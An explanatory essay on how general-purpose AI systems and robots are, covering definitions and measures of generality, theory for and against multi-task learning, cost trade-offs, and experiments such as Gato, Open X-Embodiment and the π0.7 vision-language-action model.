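# How versatile AI systems and robots are becoming, and how fast the trend may continue

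## What it means for one machine to do many tasks

A machine's versatility is the range of tasks it can do to a stated standard, taking into account the resources needed to add a task. A generalist is a system meant for many tasks, while a specialist is built or tuned for one task or a narrow family of tasks, as a chess program is. The AI systems GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are generalists because each can write software, translate a letter and work on a proof. Industrial robots fall somewhere in between, and engineers are now trying to build robots that learn household and factory jobs in roughly the way these language systems learn office jobs.

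People who forecast where this leads often disagree about the evidence. Some of the time, though, they are only counting different things.

### Four senses of "versatile"

In the simplest sense, a machine's versatility is the number of tasks it does. Tasks are hard to count because whoever lists them decides whether folding a shirt and folding a towel are one task or two.

How well the system does each task is a separate matter. Quality is how good the result is when an attempt succeeds, and reliability is how often attempts succeed. Engineers usually report reliability as a success rate, the share of attempts in which the system completes the whole task. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps. A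 single good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

Tasks also vary in how much they differ from one another. A warehouse arm that picks ten thousand kinds of parcel does many tasks, but they are all very similar. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), offers a scale for this. An image classifier trained on cats and dogs shows local generalization when it correctly labels new photographs of them. A household robot would show broad generalization if it could walk into a kitchen it had never seen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

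The last of the four senses is adaptation cost, which is the data, time, computing and human work needed to add one more task. It is the easiest to overlook, because a list of what a machine does today doesn't show what was needed to add each task.

### Three routes to many functions

A manufacturer can put several functions into one device, such as an office printer that also scans and copies. The designers choose these functions before the device is sold, and the owner cannot add more.

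A reprogrammable machine has no fixed list of tasks. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes, for automation in an industrial environment. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the same definition for its yearly statistics on robot installations. IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains that reprogrammability is the main difference between a robot, which engineers can retask in software, and a single-purpose transfer machine.

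The arm cannot do a job on its own, however. ISO treats the end-effector, meaning the gripper, welding gun or spray gun at the tip, as separate from the manipulator. It calls the complete working setup an industrial robot system, which includes the arm, the tool, any sensors the job requires and a task program. A multipurpose arm is therefore often part of a system set up for one job, and changing the job means paying for a new program and perhaps a new tool.

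In the newest approach, a system takes on a task when the user types a request or supplies a few worked examples, and nobody writes a program for that task. When this works, adding a task can take one sentence instead of weeks of engineering.

Reprogrammable machines have the longer history. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, engineers in 1936 thought in terms of different machines for different purposes. That year the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains, can read the table of behaviour of any other computing machine and do what that machine would have done. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) points out that, speed apart, one digital computer can carry out every computing process, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each. It adds that someone must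 program the computer afresh for each case, and universality does not determine who writes those programs.

In his 1954 patent application *Programmed article transfer*, the American inventor George Devol applied the idea to moving objects. He observed that human workers adapt instantly to new requirements but must be paid wages, while machines driven by specially cut cams were so expensive that they were economical only for large-volume tasks. He proposed instead a "more or less general purpose machine". A magnetic drum held a sequence of position codes, and the arm moved until a sensor read the matching code. Re-recording the drum gave the arm a new job. The first robot of this kind, the Unimate, went into a General Motors plant in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*.

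AI went through a long period of specialization. Its best-known successes were single-purpose systems: Deep Blue for chess in 1997, AlphaGo for the board game Go in 2016, and later AlphaFold for predicting the shapes of proteins. That changed with language models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic from a handful of examples in its input, without separate training for each task. Robotics researchers began to adopt this approach within a few years.

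### Models, bodies and ways of learning

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, is a foundation model that takes text and images and was not built for robots. It acts on the world through a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools and memory.

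The harness complicates any claim about what "the model" can do. Burnell and colleagues think it is increasingly impractical to test a model apart from its surroundings, and they recommend testing the whole system. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends, awkwardly, on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

In a robot, the policy is the program or model that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A dedicated robot model is a foundation model trained on robot or human movement data to act as a policy. The two most important designs here are the vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to movements, and the world-action model (WAM), which predicts future images of the scene along with the movements. Some of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls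 the robot remotely. A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its arms, grippers, legs and sensors. The embodiment sets limits that no policy can remove. For example, an arm bolted to a bench cannot fetch an object from another floor.

Suppose the owner of a table-clearing robot wants it to load the dishwasher too. The easiest approach is to tell it to. The attempt is zero-shot if the system has had no training example or demonstration of that task, which is hard to establish when the training data is vast. The owner might instead put a few examples into the model's input. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, so the new skill lasts only while the examples remain available. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on data for the particular task. It generally takes more work, but the change persists. Practice with the dishwasher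 may also affect how well the robot clears tables. Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks or robot bodies has on performance with others, and it can be positive or negative.

### Coverage, and why the threshold matters

A simple formula puts the number of tasks and the reliability of each into one figure. Give each task $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and write $s_i$ for the system's success rate on it. Choose a threshold $\tau$ that counts as good enough. Then

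$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\cdot \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the success rate reaches the threshold and 0 if it falls short.

Given ten equally weighted tasks, a specialist machine might succeed 95% of the time on one and never on the other nine, while a generalist might succeed 60% of the time on each.

| | Average success rate | Coverage at a 50% threshold | Coverage at a 90% threshold |
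|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Generalist | 60% | 100% | 0% |

The two machines are the same in the last two columns, but their ranking reverses as soon as the threshold passes 60%. Above 95%, both score zero.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of failure. If failures are obvious and harmless, as they usually are in drafting an email, the user can try again. Three independent attempts at 60% give at least one success about 94% of the time, which puts the generalist above the 90% threshold. Retrying is less useful for carrying a tray of glasses, because a single failure can break them. Reliability matters even more when tasks form a chain. Five steps in a row all succeed about 8% of the time if each has a 60% success rate, compared with 77% if each has a 95% success rate.

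An average needs no threshold, but it hides gaps. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each and leaves out physical skills. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% in total, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Under the coverage formula, those ten marks give GPT-5 50% if half marks suffice for an ability, but only 30% if the threshold is nine-tenths. These are marks for abilities, not success rates, but coverage is just as sensitive to the threshold.

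Coverage can also be the same for a true generalist and a bundle of specialists. If ten specialists sit behind one menu and each scores 95% on its own task, the bundle has full coverage of those ten tasks at the 90% threshold. It counts as one system under the rule that testers should judge the whole system. The difference shows only when both are given an eleventh task.

### Levels of AGI

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates AI systems separately on depth and breadth. In its "Levels of AGI" grid, performance is the depth of a system's abilities, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. From level 2 up, the grid compares systems with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

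| Level | Standard | Narrow: examples from 2023 | General: examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
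| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The grid's examples are from September 2023 and are now outdated, but its structure is still useful. It shows how a system can be at the top of one column and absent from the other. It also allows for uneven abilities, because a general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks and may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023, for example, were already competent at short essays, although their overall rating was "emerging".

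Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also uneven in their abilities and still count as generally intelligent. The threshold problem arises again here with two thresholds, one for how well a task must be performed and one for what share of the listed tasks must meet that standard.

The Google DeepMind grid has also drawn criticism for having only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure such systems, reports their objection that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no property. The objection seems right, and it matters for any question about a trend, because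 a yes-or-no property can change only once.

The grid has a larger gap for robots, because its general column covers only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI, so a system could reach the top level without any physical ability.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, if the aim is to measure intelligence. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task, and the score then reflects their budget and effort. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form:

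$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value}\times\text{skill}\times\text{expected}\left(\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right)\right]$$

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and it sets the task's weight in the measure. Skill is the threshold for solving the task. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience scores higher. A system that reaches the required skill in only some training runs loses credit for the runs that fall short.

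Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution for the test must depart from the shortest rule that was perfect in training. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored the earlier points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, but that program is longer. Tasks on which the shortest training rule keeps working have zero difficulty and add nothing to the learner's score.

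Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest possible program for a task. Chollet therefore built a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes with about three solved examples, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the answer grid for a new case. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that such a test may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle and little else.

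Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the definitions in this debate by whether they concern AI that can do tasks or AI that can learn them. They favor definitions based on learning and propose measuring how quickly an AI adapts to new tasks. They argue that definitions based on doing tasks require testers to keep adding benchmarks. They also criticize Chollet for calling human intelligence general while conceding that it is general only in a limited sense. This objection seems to concern his use of the word "general" more than his measure.

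For someone who only wants parcels sorted, it doesn't matter how a machine acquired that skill, and Chollet grants that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Learning efficiency matters when the work changes, because a machine that learns inefficiently needs just as much training again for every new task.

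## Theoretical arguments for and against general-purpose systems

One system may do many tasks better than separate systems would if the tasks have something in common that it needs to learn only once, but it may do worse if the tasks interfere with each other. Theorists have proved results on both sides, most of which depend on conditions that people tend to omit when citing them in arguments about AGI.

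### How learning tasks together can help

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first appeared in 2000) uses handwriting as an example. Recognizing an A and recognizing a B are separate tasks, but both become easier once a program can undo small rotations, shifts and changes of size. A program that has learned to do this from some characters needs fewer examples to learn the next one. In an experiment Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

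Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, split each learned predictor into two parts. One part is a representation, which turns the raw input into a short list of useful features and serves every task. The other is a small predictor that uses those features for a single task. With $T$ tasks and $n$ examples of each, and leaving out constants and a small statistical term, their bound has the form

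$$\text{excess error per task}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{shared}}}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{own}}}{n}}$$

Excess error is the average error across the tasks, minus the lowest average achievable with any representation of the chosen kind. $C_{\text{shared}}$ is the complexity of the representation, meaning roughly how many possibilities the learner has to choose among, and $C_{\text{own}}$ is the complexity of one task's predictor. Examples from every task help the learner find the representation, so the formula divides $C_{\text{shared}}$ by $nT$, but only a task's own examples help the learner find its predictor. Baxter's result has the same form, with each task needing roughly $C_{\text{own}}+C_{\text{shared}}/T$ examples.

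The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 examples per task.

| Tasks learned together | Excess error if most complexity is shared ($C_{\text{shared}}=100$, $C_{\text{own}}=10$) | Excess error if little is shared ($C_{\text{shared}}=10$, $C_{\text{own}}=100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Training on ten tasks instead of one halves the error when the tasks share most of their complexity, but lowers it by only about a sixth when they share little. Adding more tasks after that helps less in either case, because it never reduces the error that comes from each task's own part. A developer who already has plenty of examples for a task also gains little, since both parts of the error are already small.

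Maurer and colleagues work out a simple linear case. If 10 shared features are enough for data that vary in 1,000 dimensions, the bound for a very large number of tasks is a tenth of the bound for learning each task alone. If the data vary in only about 10 dimensions, multi-task learning offers no gain, and they conclude that it is not worth the extra computing.

A bigger limitation is that the bound measures the distance from the best shared representation, which may itself be poor if the tasks have little in common. Maurer and colleagues describe the existence of a good shared representation as a hope. The bound also covers only the average across tasks, so performance on one task can get worse while the others improve.

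On a new task, the error due to the shared representation falls as the number of training tasks grows, and extra examples of the same few tasks help much less. Once the representation is good, the new task needs only enough examples to fit its own small predictor. This is the theoretical reason to expect generalist systems to adapt to new tasks with few examples. It assumes that the new task and the training tasks come from the same source, which Baxter calls their environment.

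Broad training can also determine whether a network learns a skill at all. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones at 16 particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. Some networks also practised four easier tasks, each covering four of those positions. Within two billion samples, 27 of the 40 networks that practised the easier tasks learned the hard one, compared with none of the 40 that did not. Michaud and colleagues think this may partly explain why large general models do so well on narrow tasks. However, they call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad corpus of text.

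### The no-free-lunch theorem

The standard theoretical objection to general-purpose systems is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. It implies that every learning program has the same average accuracy on unseen examples (50% for yes-or-no questions) if the average gives equal weight to every possible problem.

Suppose a program has seen the right answers for nine inputs and must guess the tenth. For every problem whose tenth answer is "yes", there is another with the same first nine answers whose tenth is "no". Both count equally, so any method of guessing is right half the time.

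Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a finite set will do better.

The theorem supports specialists less than this suggests, because a program designed for chess also averages 50% over all possible problems. Specialists and generalists alike do better only on problems that fit their built-in assumptions. So the question is whether one set of assumptions can fit most of the problems people actually have.

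Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single learning system can do well on very different real problems. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average over all possible problems are random noise, and no program can describe their answers more briefly than by listing them. At most one string of bits in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more, while real data compress far more than that. In one experiment, the researchers laid out tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as pixels and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still did well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to the networks' bias toward simple patterns, which seems to help on real problems in very different fields.

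This is a good answer to the theorem, but it supports a general learning method more than a general trained system. The experiment did not test whether learning about airline delays helps with anything else.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects on other grounds, saying that Goldfeder and colleagues confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that human brains are general because they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, but customers for AI systems and robots also care about only a tiny part of all possible problems, so this limit may not matter much in practice.

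### Negative transfer

Negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another, is a more practical worry because it can affect tasks that people do want done. A network has a limited number of weights, so learning one task may leave less capacity for another. Training also adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error, and two tasks may require opposite adjustments to the same weight.

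Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study a seemingly easy case in which the same rule is the best answer to every task and only the data differ. They prove that unless the noise in the answers is low, no method that uses only the data can guarantee faster learning of a chosen task as the number of other tasks grows. Some datasets are misleading, and the method cannot reliably identify them. Given a ranking of the tasks by how close they are to the chosen one, a simple procedure does nearly as well as possible, sometimes by leaving tasks out.

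The lack of a guarantee does not mean failure is expected. Hanneke and Kpotufe find that simply pooling all the data is close to optimal when the noise is low. Their result also fits with the bound of Maurer and colleagues, in which the term for each task stays the same however many other tasks the learner adds.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that negative transfer will stop one AI from being the best at folding both proteins and laundry, unless it becomes specialized internally. This exception is large, because some models already send each input to a few specialized groups of weights so that conflicting tasks need not share them. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as evidence for specialization, which is fair when describing the architecture, but a customer deciding whether to buy one system or fifty would still be buying one.

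### The bitter lesson

On the other side, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes it to the falling cost of computing, and argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off.

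The best reply is that Sutton's lesson concerns methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Search and learning produced Deep Blue and AlphaGo, each of which played only one game. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson in this sense. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from specializing in proteins.

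"The Bitter Lesson" indirectly lends some support to general-purpose systems. If one method works for every task, a developer can train one model on all of them without designing anything new for each. Whether this helps depends on how much the tasks have in common. Robots raise a further difficulty because collecting data by teleoperation takes a person's time, and cheaper chips do not reduce that labor cost. A Go program, by contrast, can use more computing power to generate more practice games.

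### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes a future he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which AI as a whole can do almost everything but no single agent can. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that does a particular task within fixed limits on resources and time, in contrast to an agent with open-ended goals.

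Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, with services as tiles that cover parts of it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. The system could handle a request by representing it as a list of numbers and passing it to the service whose own list is closest. Some services develop new services, so the gaps can fill over time. To the user, the system would be as general as an AGI.

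His main argument is the division of labour. Knowledge of organic chemistry is of little use in customer relations, so separate systems can learn the two in parallel, and merging the daily work would bring little benefit. A single model that did both would need the same division inside it, where it would be harder to inspect. In terms of the multi-task bound, he is claiming that $C_{\text{shared}}$ is small for fields so far apart.

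The systems developers have built since are the strongest reply to this argument. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network architecture turned out to be best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Goldblum and colleagues soon pointed to a single architecture, the transformer, that performed well on images, language and tables. In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems in any particular domain are general ones, and that developers usually make domain-specific models by fine-tuning a foundation model. AlphaFold, the example Goldfeder and colleagues rely on most, was an exception.

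Drexler's account of how systems divide up work has held up better. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" that could emerge from many agents with complementary skills, which might together produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. Some of the differences in skill come from the agents' harnesses, so the specialists could be copies of one general model with different tools. In that case, whether Drexler or his critics were right depends on what counts as one system.

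### Language and code as common interfaces

A general system can use specialized ones only if it can communicate with them. If ten AI systems need access to 50 tools and every pair needs its own connector, engineers must write 500 connectors. With a common format, they need only 60 adapters, one for each system and tool.

Language suits this role because people have already written down what they want and how their tools work, and code suits it because most software already accepts commands from other programs. A language model asked to compare several bridge designs can use a simulator without being trained on it. The model can read the simulator's manual, write a short script to test each design, read the results, and fix the script if it fails.

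Drexler expected neural networks to use conventional software through interfaces no worse than the ones people use. He also expected progress from automating "glue code", the short programs that connect other programs. *Distributional AGI Safety* treats shared standards for connecting agents and tools, such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, as critical to a patchwork AGI. Turing's universal machine needs a program for each new task, and a language model can now often write it.

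A generalist that can call other software does not have to beat every specialist. It can use a chess engine or a protein-folding program, as long as it chooses the right one and uses the result sensibly. This approach is harder to apply to physical work. A line of code can make a gripper close, but someone must first have built a routine that closes it without crushing an egg. Only experiments can show how well language models control robots.

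### When one general system is cheaper

Suppose a general system costs $F$ to build and then $a$ for each task, which is its adaptation cost, while a specialist costs $s$ per task. For $N$ tasks, the general system is cheaper when $F+aN<sN$. If $a$ is less than $s$, this means

$$N>\frac{F}{s-a}$$

With invented figures of $100 million for $F$, $2 million for $s$ and $0.1 million for $a$, the break-even point is 52.6 tasks, so the general system is cheaper from 53 tasks upward. The next table changes only the adaptation cost, $a$.

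| Adaptation cost per task | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|
| $0 | 50 |
| $0.1 million | 52.6 |
| $0.5 million | 66.7 |
| $1 million | 100 |
| $1.5 million | 200 |
| $1.9 million | 1,000 |
| $2 million or more | Never |

Cutting the adaptation cost from $0.1 million to nothing lowers the break-even point by fewer than three tasks, while cutting it from $1.9 million to $1.5 million lowers it by 800 tasks. Cheaper adaptation therefore makes the most difference to systems that cost nearly as much to adapt as to replace. A robot that needs new demonstrations and a new gripper for each job may be one of them.

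A tenfold increase in $F$ raises the break-even point tenfold. But many customers can share this cost because, as Drexler points out, developers can spread the cost of training over any number of systems that use the result.

Running costs tend to favour small specialists. Michaud and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, which hold a great deal of knowledge that coding never requires, and a larger model generally costs more each time it runs. Let $d$ be the extra cost of each use of the general system, and let $m$ be the number of times each task comes up. The condition becomes

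$$N>\frac{F}{s-a-md}$$

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. With an extra cost of one cent per use and 100 million uses per task, the general system needs 112 tasks to come out cheaper instead of 53. At 190 million uses per task or more, it never does. Failures belong in $d$ as well. If the general system fails one percentage point more often, and each failure costs a dollar, that adds another cent per use.

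A company that constantly repeats a few jobs therefore has reason to use specialists, while one with many occasional jobs has reason to use a generalist. A company may also be able to turn a generalist into a specialist. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning, which removes the parts of a trained network that matter least for the chosen task, worked better than training a small network from scratch. Pruning lowers $s$ only when someone has already paid $F$.

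### What theory cannot settle

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a short proof that whether a system is general depends on which tasks count. A system's average score depends on the weight of each task. If any weights are allowed, a critic can put all the weight on the system's worst task, and the average then equals its score on that task. So calling a system general on the basis of its average score requires naming the tasks and their weights (the $w_i$ in the coverage formula).

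Even with an agreed list of tasks, mathematics cannot determine how much structure the tasks share. Folding a shirt and folding a towel surely have a lot in common, but it is much less clear whether writing software has anything useful in common with either. The multi-task bounds cannot settle this because they need values for $C_{\text{shared}}$ and $C_{\text{own}}$ as inputs. The practical way to find out is to train one model on many tasks and compare it with models trained on each task alone.

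## Experiments in training one model on many tasks

A laboratory that compares a jointly trained model with single-task models controls the data, the robots and the scoring, so it can often tell what caused a difference in performance. But it also chooses the tasks, so its results are a weaker guide to performance on tasks that someone else might pick.

### Gato and Open X-Embodiment

In 2022, DeepMind trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks. With the same 1.2 billion weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted text, images, button presses and arm movements into sequences of numbers and trained the network to predict what came next (Reed, Żołna, Parisotto and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato reached at least half the expert's score.

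A network can learn hundreds of skills without any of them helping it learn the others. To test whether Gato's training helped it learn new tasks, Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it on tasks they had left out of that training and compared it with networks trained from scratch. The earlier training helped on some of these tasks but not on the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because the game's images looked unlike the training data.

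In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) asked whether robots could benefit from each other's data. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, containing more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. They then trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on data from nine robot arms. To make the recordings roughly compatible, they reduced each movement to seven numbers for the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it was open. But some laboratories had recorded positions and others speeds, and their coordinates differed, so the same seven numbers could make two arms move very differently.

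Even so, pooling helped most where a laboratory had little data of its own. In those laboratories, the smaller pooled model, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often on average than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot. Where a robot already had a large dataset, RT-1-X did no better than the same design trained on that robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2-X did better. O'Neill and colleagues took this as a sign that the smaller network lacked the capacity for such varied data. Smaller gains for robots with large datasets also fit the multi-task bound.

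### How a vision-language-action model works

The robotics company Physical Intelligence released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. Its network has about five billion weights in two parts, a vision-language backbone and a smaller "action expert" (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

The model receives images from up to four cameras, usually one facing forward and one on each wrist. Each camera can also supply earlier frames, one second apart, which serve as a short memory. The model also receives the current positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt that names the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler".

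The backbone, which has four billion weights, turns all of this into an internal representation. Physical Intelligence built it from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, so the backbone had a good deal of information about kitchens and tools before it processed any robot data.

The action expert has 860 million weights and uses the backbone's representation to produce the next 50 movement commands. Using a method called flow matching, it starts with random numbers and refines them into a plausible movement in five passes. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each chunk of 50 covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. To keep the movement smooth despite the wait, Ai and colleagues simulate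 delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. The recent observations are $o_{t-T:t}$, the prompt is $C_t$, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of movement that followed in the recording. Training adjusts the weights so that, given the same observations and prompt, the model assigns the highest possible probability to the movements in the recordings. (Flow matching maximizes an approximation to this quantity.)

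The formula measures how closely the model imitates the recordings, not whether it finishes the task. If the recordings are clumsy, the model that scores best will be clumsy too.

### Mixed data and the averaging problem

A developer who wants a lot of robot data has to accept recordings that differ in style and quality. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right. A model trained to make a single prediction with the least squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup.

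Flow matching can avoid this simple form of the problem because it can generate either movement. But a faithful imitator still reproduces poor demonstrations as often as they occur in the data. Write $q$ for the quality of a recording. Then

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_q p(q\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,q)$$

If 30% of the recordings for a situation are good, a model that imitates all the recordings will produce good movements about 30% of the time. It may also change style partway through a task, since it generates a new chunk of movement several times a second.

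Ai and colleagues handle this by including $q$ in the prompt. Each training recording is labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any segments that contain mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recordings for that task. The model can then learn from poor recordings without copying them. During training, the researchers randomly leave out some labels so that the model can also work without them.

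Some instructions are hard to put into words. "Open the fridge door", for example, leaves out how the gripper should hold the handle. For these cases, a separate image model with 14 billion weights draws a subgoal image, which shows what the cameras should see at the end of the current step, and π0.7 produces movements that lead there. The image model learned from web images and videos of people as well as robot recordings, so it can often draw a sensible result for a task the robot has never done. When π0.7 uses subgoal images, it is a system of several models. Another model, built on the same design, can choose the steps.

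To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry-folding recordings by quality and speed. They then trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell, whereas without them, adding the worse recordings could reduce performance. This is good evidence that the labels caused the improvement, at least for laundry, because the two sets of models learned from the same recordings.

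### Comparison with specialists

Ai and colleagues next compared π0.7 with specialists that the company had tuned through reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises a task and is trained to repeat what works. The single general model matched the specialists' success rates at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. It also assembled more boxes and folded more of the hardest laundry items per hour. On other jobs, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it came close to specialists that had learned from demonstrations.

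Some of the generalist's training data came from the specialists, so its win is less clear than it looks. When Ai and colleagues removed all recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did significantly worse on every task from the reinforcement-learning comparison. The general model seems to have gained much of its skill from the specialists. Customers can now use one model instead of several, but the company had to build the specialists first. Building them is part of $F$, the cost of building the general system in the earlier formula.

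### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

A stronger test of transfer used two UR5e arms, heavy industrial arms with fairly imprecise grippers. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no laundry. Most of the folding recordings came from a much smaller two-armed robot.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice. The operators had plenty of experience with the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

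| | Average task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teleoperators, 30 attempts in total | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The model also changed its technique. People using the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. Replaying the recorded movements would not have produced this grip.

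These success rates are imprecise. A rate of about 80% over 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from roughly 63% to 90%, and Ai and colleagues don't report the number of attempts for π0.7. The teleoperators' 80.6% also can't be a simple share of 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The comparison applies only to first attempts, because people would probably improve after a few shirts.

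*Being-H0.5* (January 2026), from another team, had already reported a weaker version of the same effect. A single model completed tasks on a real robot, Adam-U, without any demonstrations of those tasks on that robot. Its success rates were low, but the finding makes it less likely that the shirt-folding result depends on something peculiar to Physical Intelligence's data.

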